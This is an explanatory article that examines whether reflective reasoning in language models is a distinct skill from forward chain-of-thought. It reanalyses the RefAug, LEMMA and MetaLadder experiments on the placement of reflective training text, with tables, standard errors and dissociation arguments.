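# Is reflective reasoning a separate skill from chain-of-thought in language models? The experiments and how to test it

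## Forward reasoning, reflection and why the order of text matters

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time. Given a mathematics question, it often writes out some steps before its final answer, and researchers call those steps chain-of-thought. Forward reasoning goes from a question to a first answer. Reflective reasoning takes an existing solution as its input. The model can look for a mistake in the solution, argue that it is right, find another way to reach the same result, or apply the method to a harder problem.

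Whether reflective reasoning is a separate skill matters in practice because it could affect whether explanatory text in training data should go before or after the solution. In *Learn Beyond The Answer*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2024) reported that text in either position helped about equally on single questions, but that only text after the solution helped with follow-up questions and error correction. They concluded that reflective reasoning "demands distinct capabilities". Whether such a comparison can support that conclusion depends on what a model learns from text in each position.

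### How a model learns from text

Models read and write tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Training runs this process over existing text. At each position the model makes its prediction, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that really follows: about 0.69 for a token it gave an even chance, 4.6 for one it gave a chance of one in a hundred. For a text of T predictions,

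loss = −(1/T) × Σ log P(next token | all tokens so far)

and training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network, to bring this average down. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* describes two features of the procedure that carry most of the argument below. Each prediction depends only on earlier tokens. And during training the model always receives the correct earlier text, whatever it would have guessed itself, a practice that goes by the name of teacher forcing.

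After this stage, a model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a model given "What is the capital of France?" may continue with a question about the capital of Germany. Supervised fine-tuning addresses this by training the model further, with the same kind of loss, on requests paired with good responses. Zhang and colleagues, like many others, compute the loss only on the response, so the model learns to write whatever the researchers put there and uses the request only as context.

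Chain-of-thought became popular as a prompting technique in which the prompt includes example problems with their steps written out. To test whether such examples merely help a model retrieve relevant knowledge, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) placed the steps after the answer, where they should still help if retrieval were the whole explanation. They did not help. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, summarise the result as showing that a model that answers first and reasons afterwards does about as well as one that writes out no reasoning. The test changed the prompt but not the model's weights, so it does not settle what happens when a model is trained on reasoning placed before or after the answer.

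Much of the explanatory text used for training comes from other models. In teacher-student distillation, a large model (the teacher) writes explanations for a set of questions, and researchers fine-tune a smaller model (the student) on them. Wadhwa and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct as the teacher and GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and Gemma-2B as students. Researchers can give the teacher the correct answer before it writes. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Distilling Reasoning Ability from Large Language Models with Adaptive Thinking*, ask it to think step by step about why the known answer is correct, which reduces mistakes. The resulting text explains an answer the teacher already had, even if researchers later move the explanation in front of the answer.

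### One problem in two orders

Suppose a shop sells pens at three for £2. What do twelve cost? Zhang and colleagues added to each training solution a reflective section, meaning another way to solve the problem plus a generalised or harder version of it. With back placement, where the added text follows the solution, a miniature example for the pens would read:

> Twelve pens make four sets of three, and four sets at £2 each cost £8. The answer is £8. By another method, one pen costs 2/3 of a pound, and 12 × 2/3 = 8. In general, n pens cost 2n/3 pounds.

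With front placement the same sentences come in the other order:

> Another method is to start from the price of one pen, which is 2/3 of a pound, so 12 pens cost 12 × 2/3 = £8. In general, n pens cost 2n/3 pounds. Twelve pens make four sets of three, and four sets at £2 each cost £8. The answer is £8.

The front version reads a little oddly because "another method" refers to a method that has not appeared yet, and the result, 8, appears before the solution begins.

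Call the question q, the solution a and the added text r. The chain rule of probability splits the probability of a and r together in two ways:

P(a, r | q) = P(a | q) × P(r | q, a)

P(a, r | q) = P(r | q) × P(a | q, r)

As statements about one probability distribution, the two lines are equal. But a language model predicts from left to right, so the order of the training text decides which pair of factors it practises. Taking logarithms turns each product into a sum, and apart from the averaging over tokens the losses are

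back placement: −log P(a | q) − log P(r | q, a)

front placement: −log P(r | q) − log P(a | q, r)

Chen and colleagues write out both objectives for the case where a is just a short answer. Their equations show the product of the two logarithms, but the chain rule gives their sum.

In the pen example, back placement trains the model to solve the problem from the question alone, then to find the price of one pen with the £8 solution already in the text. Front placement trains it to produce the single-pen price and the formula from the question alone. When it then reaches the four sets of three, it can copy the total from the earlier text. Chen and colleagues argue more generally that explanations usually contain the answer, so a model trained with the explanation first comes to rely on the explanation more than on the question.

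Zhang and colleagues open every reflective section with the word "Reflection:" and, at test time, halt generation when that word appears. With this early stopping, the back-placement model writes a and none of r. Letting it continue would not change a, because each token depends only on the tokens before it. So if training on r has improved the answers, it must have done so by changing the weights. Wadhwa and colleagues draw the same inference from their own experiments with text after the answer, and suggest that the mechanism is a richer training signal.

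Training on r might improve the weights in two ways. The same network predicts a and r, so practice at finding the price of one pen can carry over to the next price problem. More directly, a transformer (the standard design for language models) predicts r using internal representations that it computed while reading q and a. Learning from errors in predicting r therefore also changes how the network processes the question, and the representations can come to hold information they previously lacked. Some added texts may still teach the model little that it can use on new problems.

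Front placement can change the weights too, but it also affects the answer through the text itself, because the model writes r before a and r acts as chain-of-thought. A correct price per pen makes £8 easy to reach, while a mistake in that price is likely to make the total wrong. Chen and colleagues regard such mistakes as the main weakness of putting explanations first, since small models make them often.

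Text that comes before an answer can influence it, but whether it does, and how much, has to be tested. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) cuts the chain-of-thought short and asks for the answer early. If the answer stays the same, the remaining steps probably didn't affect it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) replaces the steps with an ellipsis or plants a mistake in them, and finds that models often reason after the fact on its tasks.

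A front-versus-back ablation compares models trained on the same added text in the two positions. It therefore changes what the model predicts r from, what it predicts a from, and how much it writes before it answers, all at the same time.

The factors also suggest why placement might matter for reflective tasks, which are tests that supply earlier work. A follow-up question comes with the earlier question and solution in the input, and back placement trains P(r | q, a), which has the same layout. Front placement has no term in which the model continues to something new after finishing a solution. Better scores on follow-up questions could therefore come from practice with this layout rather than from a reflective skill. The match is looser for error correction, because the test solution is wrong and most training solutions are right.

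### Worked solutions and bare answers

The pens solution contains its own steps. It is a worked solution, and it is useful to split it into the steps c and the final answer y, so that

P(a | q) = P(c | q) × P(y | q, c)

Adding r at the end leaves all of this in place, and the model still writes a chain-of-thought before £8. In other experiments, a is only the final answer, such as "£8" or the letter of a multiple-choice option. Then r is normally the explanation itself (twelve pens make four sets, and so on), and putting it at the end leaves no chain-of-thought before the answer. The table lists what the model writes before its final answer at test time.

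| Training target | Back placement, early stopping | Front placement |
|---|---|---|
| Worked solution | The steps c | The added text r, then the steps c |
| Bare answer | Nothing | The explanation r |

With worked solutions, the comparison is between an ordinary chain-of-thought and a longer one. A win for back placement would be unremarkable there, because the model keeps all the reasoning it would otherwise have had. With bare answers, a win would be surprising, because a model that writes no reasoning would be beating one that does.

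The two are easy to confuse because Zhang and colleagues call the whole worked solution "the answer", while Chen and colleagues use the same term for the final result alone. The distinction also matters for *Task Format as a Factor in Adaptation* (2026), which deals with classifying prompts as safe or unsafe and describes the best position for an explanation as unsettled. It cites evidence from Wadhwa and colleagues that concerns bare answers and leaves the question open for worked solutions.

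### Activities that go by the name of reflection

Zhang and colleagues take their definition of reflection from a mathematics education book, *Thinking mathematically* by Mason, Burton and Stacey (1982), which they cite with Stacey first. It describes reflection as "to review thoughtfully, consider alternatives and follow extensions". They based the two halves of the reflective section on alternatives and extensions. Neither half requires the model to find a fault in the solution.

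The reflective section is therefore an exercise in extending a solution. Going from £8 for twelve pens to 2n/3 pounds for n pens starts from a solution but doesn't require deciding whether that solution is right. It is also close to forward reasoning, since the arithmetic is much the same.

Justifying means giving reasons for an answer already written. The prompts in *Post-Reasoning* (2026), for example, tell the model to state its final answer immediately and then justify it. A model that has wrongly answered £9 can defend £9 fluently, and the instruction doesn't require it to notice the mistake.

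A model checking an answer has to judge whether it is right, and either verdict must be possible. For example, the model might be given the claim that four sets of pens at £2 each cost £9. One way to check this is to solve the problem again and compare the totals, which is forward reasoning followed by a comparison.

Correcting means replacing a wrong solution with a new one. Whether it includes checking depends on the prompt. If the model is told that £9 is wrong, as in the error-correction test that Zhang and colleagues used, it can solve the problem afresh without checking the first solution. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier work as showing that models can often fix a mistake once someone has identified it but struggle to find it themselves. A gain in correcting is therefore weak evidence of a gain in checking, and a gain in extending is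 even weaker evidence.

### What "distinct skill" could mean

In the weakest sense, a skill is distinct if models don't learn it from ordinary solutions, however many they see, and need training examples of another kind. That need matters to anyone assembling a training set, but it is weak evidence about the nature of the skill, because ordinary solutions might lack only something as simple as the layout of a conversation with several questions.

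A second reading is that some change to a model affects its test score on one kind of task but not the other, which psychologists call a dissociation. Zhang and colleagues base their claim on this type of evidence.

The most demanding reading of "separate skill" is that the model uses different internal mechanisms for reflection and forward reasoning. Bertolazzi and colleagues looked for these mechanisms as circuits, small sets of components and connections that are enough to reproduce a model's behaviour on a task. They studied four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters on word problems that add two single-digit numbers. All four could compute the sum without error. But when they judged someone else's solution, they relied heavily on components that only compare the number in the sum with the number in the final sentence. This comparison could not detect a mistake that appeared in both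 places (5 + 8 = 16, so Jane has 16 apples), and the smallest general-purpose model, Qwen-2.5-1.5B, handled only about 12% of such cases correctly.

The weakness may arise because the checking circuits are in the middle layers of the network and run before the higher layers have finished working out the sum. When the researchers copied a representation from a high layer back into an early one, most of the weakness disappeared. This is good evidence that computing and checking use separate mechanisms, though only for tiny sums, small models and immediate verdicts. A chain-of-thought might avoid the problem, because a model that first writes out 5 + 8 = 13 puts the result into the text, where later steps can use it.

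How separate two mechanisms look depends partly on the measure. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for grammatical tasks with circuits for other uses of language. It measured how many components the circuits share and whether a circuit for one task can perform another, and only the second measure gave evidence of a separation. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, found largely separate circuits for language and arithmetic in five models. Both studies illustrate the kind of evidence needed to show that forward and reflective reasoning use separate mechanisms, though neither compares the two.

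The readings do not imply one another. Bertolazzi and colleagues found separate circuits inside single models, but this does not show whether computing and checking need separate training sets. Conversely, a new kind of training data might raise scores on follow-up questions by teaching a format, while the same mechanisms still do the mathematics.

### Single and double dissociation

The idea of a dissociation comes from the study of brain injuries. *Neuropsychological assessment methodology revisited* uses the textbook example, in which damage to Broca's area impairs speech production and damage to Wernicke's area impairs speech comprehension. In language models, changes to the training data can take the place of injuries. The scores below are invented. Both changes start from the same model, which gets 60% on single questions and 40% on reflective tasks.

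| Change to the training data | Single-question accuracy | Reflective-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Change A | 60% (no change) | 55% (up 15 points) |
| Change B | 72% (up 12 points) | 40% (no change) |

Change A affects one ability and not the other, which on its own is a single dissociation. Change B does the reverse, so together they form a double dissociation.

The second row rules out the explanation that both scores depend on a single quantity, such as general competence, and rise or stay level as it increases. Change A alone fits this explanation, because it could have raised competence in a range where the single-question test was insensitive. The two rows together don't fit, because whichever changed model has more competence should do at least as well on both tests, yet model A is ahead on reflective tasks and model B on single questions. Schmidt and Biafora (2023), in *A theory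 of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm*, give the general argument for measures of visual awareness, with a slightly different definition in which one manipulation raises one measure and lowers another.

Zhang and colleagues' result fits the pattern of change A. Moving the added text from front to back barely changed single-question accuracy but raised scores on reflective tasks. A difference in the tests' sensitivity could produce the same pattern. Ruling that out would require a second change that affects single-question accuracy but leaves reflective scores about the same.

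Testing for a double dissociation means comparing different models on the same test. Suppose one model scores 90% on single questions and 70% on reflective tasks, and another scores 20% and 50%. This resembles a double dissociation because each model does better on a different kind of task, but the first model beats the second on both. Bullinaria explains in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* how a single resource can produce this pattern if the two tasks depend on it in different ways.

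Even a double dissociation does not establish separate mechanisms. Bullinaria and Chater argued in 1995, from simulations of damaged neural networks, that networks without separate modules show only single dissociations, provided the networks are not too small. Bullinaria later found an exception. General damage to a network with no modules produced a strong double dissociation between common irregular items and rare regular ones, because frequency and regularity protect items in different ways. Chater rejects double dissociation altogether as a way of uncovering modules. For language models, a double dissociation in test scores would strongly support the second reading of "distinct skill", but the third would still need evidence from inside the network.

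## Reflection added after worked solutions: the RefAug experiment

Zhang and colleagues published a method called reflective augmentation, or RefAug, in 2024. They tested it on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. Far stronger models exist now, so the absolute scores are of historical interest, but how the scores change with the training text still matters. The RefAug figures below are for Mistral.

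### Building the training examples

The usual way to enlarge a mathematics training set is to add new questions or more solutions to existing ones. RefAug keeps the same questions and adds a reflective section after each worked solution. To produce these sections, the researchers gave GPT-4-turbo (then one of OpenAI's strongest models) each question with its worked solution. Each section contains an alternative method and either an abstraction (the problem in general form) or an analogy (a harder problem that can be solved by the same method).

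The training loss covers both the solution and the reflective section. At test time, a model trained to write the reflection before the solution used about 980 tokens per answer, while one trained to write it after the solution, and stopped before reaching it, used about 219. If the training examples have similar proportions, the reflective section makes up more than three quarters of each response and supplies most of the terms in the loss, even though the second model never writes it at test time.

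Zhang and colleagues also trained models with only one part of the reflection section, either the alternative method or the follow-up problem. Each part alone improved on ordinary training, and the full section did better than either. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reflection, because an alternative method is also another solution to the original problem, and a follow-up problem with its answer is also another worked example. Some of the benefit could come from training on more ordinary mathematics.

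### The reflective tasks

Two of the three reflective tasks that Zhang and colleagues used come from *MathChat* (Liang, Yu and colleagues, 2024). The two papers share five authors. Both tasks start from the 1,319 test questions of GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems, and GPT-4 generated most of the rest.

The follow-up task is a conversation with three questions. In one example, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June, and the first question is how much he spends in total. In the second question, his July spending is 20% higher than June's. In the third, he saves 15% of the July amount and splits the rest equally among three causes. GPT-4 wrote the later questions and their reference answers, and GPT-4 and Claude checked and revised them. The researchers wrote replacements by hand for the 7.6% that still failed. During the test, the model's own earlier answers stay in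 the conversation, right or wrong, so a mistake about June's spending will usually make the later answers wrong too.

Some follow-up questions can be answered without the earlier turns. In another conversation, about how much fabric a robe takes, the third question includes all the facts needed: one robe takes 3 bolts, and each further robe takes one bolt more than the last. A model can work out from that question alone that three robes need 12 bolts. So part of the task is ordinary forward reasoning preceded by a lot of text.

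For the error-correction task, GPT-4 wrote a deliberately wrong solution to each GSM8K question. In one example, John buys two pairs of shoes for each of three children at $60 a pair, and the supplied solution gives $180 instead of $360. The user replies that this isn't quite right and asks for another check. Scoring compares the last number in the model's reply with the original GSM8K answer.

The model can write a completely new solution instead of repairing the old one, and Liang and colleagues noticed that models trained only on problem-solving data tend to do this. Such a model is in effect answering a single question, with the old solution as a distraction.

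The scores do not cleanly measure mathematical ability either. GPT-4-turbo solved 94.6% of the questions from scratch but got only 81.1% right in the error-correction version, although it could have ignored the wrong attempt and solved the problem again. The scoring rule may be part of the reason, because it takes the last number in a reply as the answer, and a chatty reply may end with a different number.

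Liang and colleagues also built an error-analysis task, in which a model has to notice the mistake for itself. Specialised mathematics models did badly on it, often repeating the wrong solution or approving it. Zhang and colleagues did not include this task, so their results provide little evidence about how well models can find mistakes.

The third reflective task comes from *MINT* (2023), a benchmark that gives a model a limited number of turns to solve a problem. On each turn, the model can run code or propose a solution, and a simulated user responds. In the setting with the least feedback, the user says at most once whether the proposal is right or wrong. In a richer setting, the user gives feedback in ordinary language. The final success rate depends on both the model's ability to solve the problem unaided and its ability to use feedback, so the improvement from the first turn to the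 last is more informative. As in error correction, an outside source tells the model that something is wrong.

### Reflective sections compared with more solutions

Zhang and colleagues compared RefAug with ordinary training on the original solutions and with answer augmentation, which adds more worked solutions by GPT-4-turbo to the same questions but no reflective text. The table shows results for the four combinations. Its single-question column is an average over seven tests, and all reflective sections here come after the solution.

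| Training data | Single questions | Follow-up, third turn | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 40.15 | 15.25 | 50.68 |
| Original solutions, with reflective sections | 46.95 | 27.54 | 72.99 |
| Answer-augmented | 47.88 | 23.60 | 72.08 |
| Answer-augmented, with reflective sections | 56.80 | 36.19 | 80.20 |

Adding reflective sections to the original solutions raised the score by 6.8 points on single questions, 12.3 on the third turn and 22.3 on error correction. The larger gains on the last two suggest at first sight that reflection has a special effect on reflective tasks.

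The third row complicates this, because the 7-billion-parameter model improved almost as much at error correction when trained on extra forward solutions, which contain no reflection. Those solutions raised its accuracy by 21.4 points, from about 51% to 72.08%. Reflective sections raised it to 72.99%, a difference of 12 questions out of 1,319. On the third turn, reflective sections did better than extra solutions, but only by about 4 points.

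The conventional expansion methods that Zhang and colleagues tried raised error correction to between 61% and 72%, from 50.68% with training on the original solutions. This contradicts their statement that expanding the data in conventional ways hurts error correction. The table does support a weaker claim, that conventional expansion helped error correction less than expansion plus reflection did. Reflective sections still added 8.1 points to the answer-augmented model's error correction score, 12.6 to its third-turn score and 8.9 to its single-question score, so reflective text and conventionally expanded data are not interchangeable.

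The result of a further experiment is harder to explain. Zhang and colleagues had an open LLaMA model write the reflective sections instead of GPT-4-turbo. The model trained on these sections matched the GPT-4-turbo version on single questions, but its error correction score was 50.00%, slightly below that of the model with ordinary training. The sections had the same position and two-part structure as before, so practice at writing reflective text after a solution is not enough to improve error correction, even when the text is good enough to improve performance on single questions.

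LLaMA's sections raised single-question accuracy without changing error correction, while switching the annotator to GPT-4-turbo raised error correction without changing single-question accuracy. This resembles a double dissociation, but the models' ranking does not reverse between the tests: the GPT-4-turbo version does at least as well as the LLaMA version on both, and the LLaMA version does about as well as or better than ordinary training on both. A single scale of competence could produce this pattern if the single-question tests respond to improvement at the lower end and the error-correction test responds only further up.

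It is unclear why the annotator matters so much. GPT-4 wrote the wrong solutions in the test, so familiarity with the writing of closely related models might help. That would also explain why GPT-4-turbo's forward solutions worked nearly as well as its reflective sections. Another possibility is that LLaMA's sections are correct but less varied.

### The front-versus-back ablation

Zhang and colleagues compared two models trained on answer-augmented data, one with the reflective sections before the solutions and the other with the same sections after them.

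| Reflective section | Single questions | Follow-up, second turn | Follow-up, third turn | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.88 | 34.29 | 23.60 | 72.08 |
| Front placement | 55.34 | 30.96 | 20.64 | 68.29 |
| Back placement | 56.80 | 44.92 | 36.19 | 80.20 |

On single questions, the two placements raised scores by 7.5 and 8.9 points. On the reflective tasks, back placement raised scores by 8 to 13 points over the model with no reflective text, while front placement lowered them by 3 to 4.

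The standard error estimates how much a model's score could vary by chance with the choice of test questions. If a model answers a proportion p of n questions correctly, the standard error of that proportion is √(p(1 − p)/n). With n = 1,319 and p = 0.4492, this is 0.0137, or about 1.4 points. For the difference between two models, the squared standard error is the sum of the two models' squared standard errors. The next table gives each difference in points, with its standard error in brackets.

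| Difference | Follow-up, second turn | Follow-up, third turn | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back minus front | +14.0 (1.9) | +15.6 (1.7) | +11.9 (1.7) |
| Front minus none | −3.3 (1.8) | −3.0 (1.6) | −3.8 (1.8) |

The gap between back and front placement is seven to nine standard errors, too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The evidence that front placement does harm is much weaker. The three differences behind it are each around two standard errors, the conventional threshold for taking a result seriously, and they aren't independent because the second and third turns come from the same conversations.

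These standard errors treat the models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. The models answered the same questions, and a question that is hard for one is probably hard for the others, so comparing them question by question would usually be more precise. But the standard errors also leave out random variation in training. Two runs on identical data can end a point or two apart because of the random order of the examples. Zhang and colleagues drew the annotations three times to check that their results did not depend on one batch of text, but the placement comparison has only one score for each model. Random variation in training could easily produce a gap of 3 points but is unlikely to produce one of 12 or more.

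The inference also depends on the near-tie on single questions, where back placement is ahead by 1.46 points. If each of the seven tests had a thousand questions, the standard error of this difference would be roughly 0.8 points, so the figures are compatible with either no difference or a modest advantage for back placement. In either case, the gap on the reflective tasks is at least eight times as large.

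### Do first-turn mistakes explain the follow-up gap?

In a conversation where mistakes carry forward, a model that does badly at the start will also do badly later. One way to allow for this is to divide later accuracy by first-turn accuracy. For the second turn, the ratios are 0.52 with no reflective text, 0.43 with front placement and 0.62 with back placement. The first-turn accuracies are about 66%, 72% and 72%, respectively, so the front and back models do about equally well on the first question and diverge on the second.

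Front placement looks worse by this measure than in the raw scores. It raised first-turn accuracy by about six points, which should have helped the second turn, but the ratio fell from 0.52 to 0.43, a drop of about three standard errors. The raw scores leave some doubt about whether front placement does harm, but there is much less doubt that its gains on single questions fail to carry over to the second turn.

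Liang and colleagues suggest a more specific yardstick, the square of first-turn accuracy. Second-turn accuracy would equal this if a model were equally accurate on every turn and each answer depended on the one before. They found that specialised mathematics models fall below it and general-purpose ones exceed it, and took the shortfall as a sign of weak reasoning over dialogue. But in their own figures, GPT-4o scored 95.7% on the first turn and only 77.7% on the second, well below the expected 92% or so. The later questions must be harder. The ratios are useful for comparing models on the same conversations, but there is no particular value that a good model should reach.

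The pattern is slightly different between the second and third turns. Third-turn accuracy is 0.69 of second-turn accuracy with no reflective text, 0.67 with front placement and 0.81 with back placement, so the front model keeps about as much of its accuracy as the one with no reflective text.

### What the placement comparison leaves open

Several features of the result support Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that reflective reasoning is a distinct capability. The gap is large, it appears on different kinds of tasks, and the front model was trained on exactly the same reflective text.

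That last fact also counts against the inference. Both models were trained to write alternative methods, general forms and harder variants, in the same quantities. Even in a front-placed section, the harder variant comes after a kind of solution, the alternative method. If training in considering alternatives and extensions is what matters, both models had it. Only the back model was trained to continue after a finished answer to the question. That is much narrower than reflective reasoning, and it matches the layout of the reflective tasks.

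**Familiarity with the layout.** Liang and colleagues have evidence that a model can get better at follow-up questions without any training in mathematical reflection. They fine-tuned a Mistral model on about 540,000 mathematics examples, and it scored 70.2% on the first turn and 32.3% on the second. They trained another version with about 53,000 general instructions and responses added. Its first-turn accuracy was almost the same, at 70.7%, but its second-turn accuracy was 40.6%. This raised the ratio of second-turn to first-turn accuracy from 0.46 to 0.57. For Gemma, the ratio rose from 0.42 to 0.60, an increase close to the difference between front and back placement in the RefAug experiment.

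Training on general instructions teaches a model to read varied requests and do what each one requires. The instructions may include a little mathematics, as Liang and colleagues point out, but they are not exercises in looking back on solutions. The improvement suggests that models trained only on mathematics questions become less likely to use other information in the input, and that quite different kinds of text can reverse this. Reflection placed after the solution may be one of them.

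Liang and colleagues don't think unfamiliar formatting explains all the difficulty. When they put the whole conversation into a single question, the format their mathematics models were trained on, scores improved substantially but stayed low. The symbols that mark the turns therefore can't be the whole problem, though the models may still have attended to only part of the conversation.

The explanation does not extend to error correction, because adding the general instructions barely changed that score (69.5% against 70.2% for Mistral and 62.6% against 62.7% for Gemma). Performance on follow-up questions and performance on error correction therefore depend on different training data, so it is risky to treat them as two measures of one reflective skill.

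A front-placement model writes its reflective section before every solution. If all that text stays in the conversation, the model has already written nearly 2,000 tokens by the third question, compared with about 440 for the back-placement model. Much of the front-placement model's text is about harder variants that nobody asked about, with their own numbers and answers, and the model might mistakenly use one of those figures when answering the next question.

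Zhang and colleagues say that they include earlier solutions in later turns, but not whether they first removed the front-placed sections. The token counts also seem to come from models trained on the original solutions, so counts for the answer-augmented models in the ablation may differ somewhat.

Even if the text stayed in, clutter is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The clutter roughly doubles between the second question and the third, so the front model should lose extra accuracy there. Instead it kept 0.67 of its accuracy, close to the 0.69 for the model that wrote no reflective text. Error correction has no clutter of this kind, because GPT-4 wrote the earlier solution and kept it short, yet the front model was still 11.9 points behind.

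GPT-4-turbo wrote each reflection to follow a solution, so it reads awkwardly in front of one. Putting the reflection first still gained 7.5 points on single questions, so the awkwardness can't be very damaging in general. It may matter more when the input already contains a conversation. If asked to check the $180 answer for John's shoes, a model trained this way would start on an alternative method and a harder variant before returning to the shoes. Its training included no examples of what to reflect on when a wrong solution is present.

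Mistakes in the front-placed section can also carry over into the answer, and they are more likely on follow-up questions, which are harder than the original ones. But the seven single-question tests also include some hard problems, and placing the section before the solution worked nearly as well on those tests as placing it after.

Error-correction scores are easier to interpret alongside first-turn accuracy, since both use the same 1,319 questions. The model trained without reflective text solved about 66% from scratch and 72% after seeing a wrong attempt, a rise of 6 points. The back model rose 8 points, from about 72% to 80%, while the front model fell about 4 points, from about 72% to 68%. Relative to first-turn accuracy, the back model therefore gained hardly more from a second try than the model trained without reflective text. This suggests that front placement interferes with error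 correction, which ordinary training handles reasonably well, and that most of back placement's advantage over ordinary training comes from solving the problems better on the first turn.

This makes the comparison between front and back a poor measure of a distinct reflective skill, though it doesn't refute the idea that one exists. The front model may be failing for reasons unrelated to that skill. Telling these explanations apart would require training more models, for example one with unrelated text after the solution.

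### A later test of the back-placement version

Pan, Li and colleagues (2025) rebuilt RefAug in *LEMMA* as one of several baselines for their own method, which trains a model on wrong steps followed by corrections. They used LLaMA3-8B, a slightly larger and newer model. Their main version combined the published reflective sections with a similar number of GPT-4-turbo solutions, which corresponds to answer augmentation with back placement. They also made a version about three times as large, using GPT-4o to write three reflective sections and three solutions per question.

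| Training data for LLaMA3-8B | Examples | First turn | Third turn | Error correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original solutions | 15,000 | 63.2 | 28.3 | 66.1 |
| MetaMath | 395,000 | 80.3 | 40.1 | 66.6 |
| GPT-4o solutions | 89,000 | 78.8 | 37.9 | 80.0 |
| RefAug | 30,000 | 69.3 | 36.5 | 82.7 |
| RefAug, enlarged | 90,000 | 71.7 | 38.6 | 83.8 |

MetaMath is a large training set of rephrased questions, additional solutions and problems that work backwards from the answer. It has no reflective sections, but training on it gave better third-turn results than training on either version of RefAug. The fairest comparison is between the enlarged RefAug and the GPT-4o solutions, because the two sets have the same size and annotator. RefAug is ahead by 0.7 points on the third turn, which is well within sampling error, and by 3.8 points on error correction, which is about two and a half standard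 errors.

This retest supports a smaller claim than the original paper's. Reflective sections help with error correction, but forward solutions from a strong teacher provide most of the benefit, and essentially all of it for follow-up questions. Pan and colleagues had a reason to make their own method look good, and it beats RefAug in every column. But that gives them no obvious reason to favour plain GPT-4o solutions over RefAug.

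The MetaMath row also shows the crossover that was missing from the LLaMA-annotated experiment. Compared with the original solutions, MetaMath raised first-turn accuracy by 17 points but error correction by only half a point, while RefAug raised first-turn accuracy by 6 points and error correction by nearly 17. Because each method is ahead on a different measure, a single scale of competence cannot account for both results. Correcting an answer in this test therefore involves something that single-question accuracy doesn't measure.

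Training on the GPT-4o solutions brought error correction to 80.0%, even though they contain no looking back, alternatives or extensions, so the improvement need not come from reflective training. Familiarity with OpenAI's writing doesn't neatly explain it either, because a model that Pan and colleagues trained on DART-Math, a set of solutions from a different teacher, reached 80.6%. It is unknown what these data sets share that MetaMath lacks.

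The retest also gives some support to the claim that expanding the data can hurt error correction. When LLaMA3-8B was trained on about 87,000 examples that included its own correct solutions, its error-correction score fell from 66.1% to 62.6%, a drop of just under two standard errors. The effect of expansion seems to depend heavily on where the new solutions come from.

The first turn of the follow-up task is the GSM8K test, so the two scores should agree, but they don't. Pan and colleagues report 69.3% on the first turn and 75.9% on GSM8K for RefAug, and 78.8% and 72.1% for the GPT-4o solutions. Using the first-turn scores, RefAug keeps 0.65 of its accuracy on the second turn and the GPT-4o solutions keep 0.58. Using the GSM8K scores, the order reverses, with 0.59 and 0.63, so no conclusion about retention is safe. The crossover between MetaMath and RefAug remains with the GSM8K scores,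 but MetaMath's lead on solving shrinks from 11 points to 3.3, only about two standard errors.

Pan and colleagues trained no front-placement model, so their results are evidence about the value of reflective sections but not about where to place them. *MetaLadder* (2025) again moved the RefAug text to the front, and front placement did better on single questions.

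## A rerun in which front placement did better

In *MetaLadder*, Honglin Lin and colleagues retrained RefAug as a baseline for their own method. Moving RefAug's text to the front produced small gains, but they appeared with both models the researchers tried and on both tests in the comparison, GSM8K and MATH (a set of 5,000 competition problems).

### Solving a similar problem first

The method, also called MetaLadder, imitates how a person facing an unfamiliar problem remembers a similar one. After reading a question, the model writes a note on the type of problem and how to solve it. Next it makes up an analogous problem and solves that. It then copies out the original question and writes the solution. For each training example, GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, was given the correct solution and wrote the note and the analogy.

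One training question asks what Michael pays for a $430 suit and $190 shoes after a $100 discount. In the analogy, Sarah buys an $850 laptop and a $50 mouse with $150 off, for a total of $750. Lin and colleagues call this added text reflective data, but at that point the model has not yet attempted Michael's question, so it has no attempt to reflect on. The text is forward reasoning that works through a similar problem first.

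The researchers trained LLaMA3-8B and DeepSeekMath-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, on the 15,000 training questions of GSM8K and MATH. Across six tests, LLaMA3-8B averaged 36.1 with ordinary training and 39.4 with MetaLadder, while DeepSeekMath averaged 47.3 and 52.1. Extra practice accounts for a good part of these gains, since adding the same analogous problems to the training set as separate examples raised the averages to 38.1 and 51.1.

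### Both texts in both positions

| Added text | LLaMA3-8B, GSM8K | LLaMA3-8B, MATH | DeepSeekMath, GSM8K | DeepSeekMath, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefAug, back | 59.7 | 20.3 | 67.4 | 35.1 |
| RefAug, front (Pre-RefAug) | 61.0 | 21.7 | 69.1 | 37.5 |
| MetaLadder, back (Post-MetaLadder) | 64.1 | 21.9 | 70.3 | 37.1 |
| MetaLadder, front | 66.2 | 22.4 | 69.4 | 38.6 |

Front placement scores higher in every comparison except one of the eight, DeepSeekMath with MetaLadder's text on GSM8K. Averaged over the two tests, its lead with RefAug's text is about 1.4 points for LLaMA3-8B and 2.1 for DeepSeekMath. With MetaLadder's text, its lead is 1.3 points for LLaMA3-8B and 0.3 for DeepSeekMath.

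The MetaLadder comparison moves only some of the text. In the back version, the note and the analogy go after the solution, but the copied-out question stays in front of it. This matters because the copied question seems to contribute a lot to the score. Removing it from the full method lowered LLaMA3-8B's GSM8K score from 66.2 to 61.6, a bigger loss than from removing the note or the analogy.

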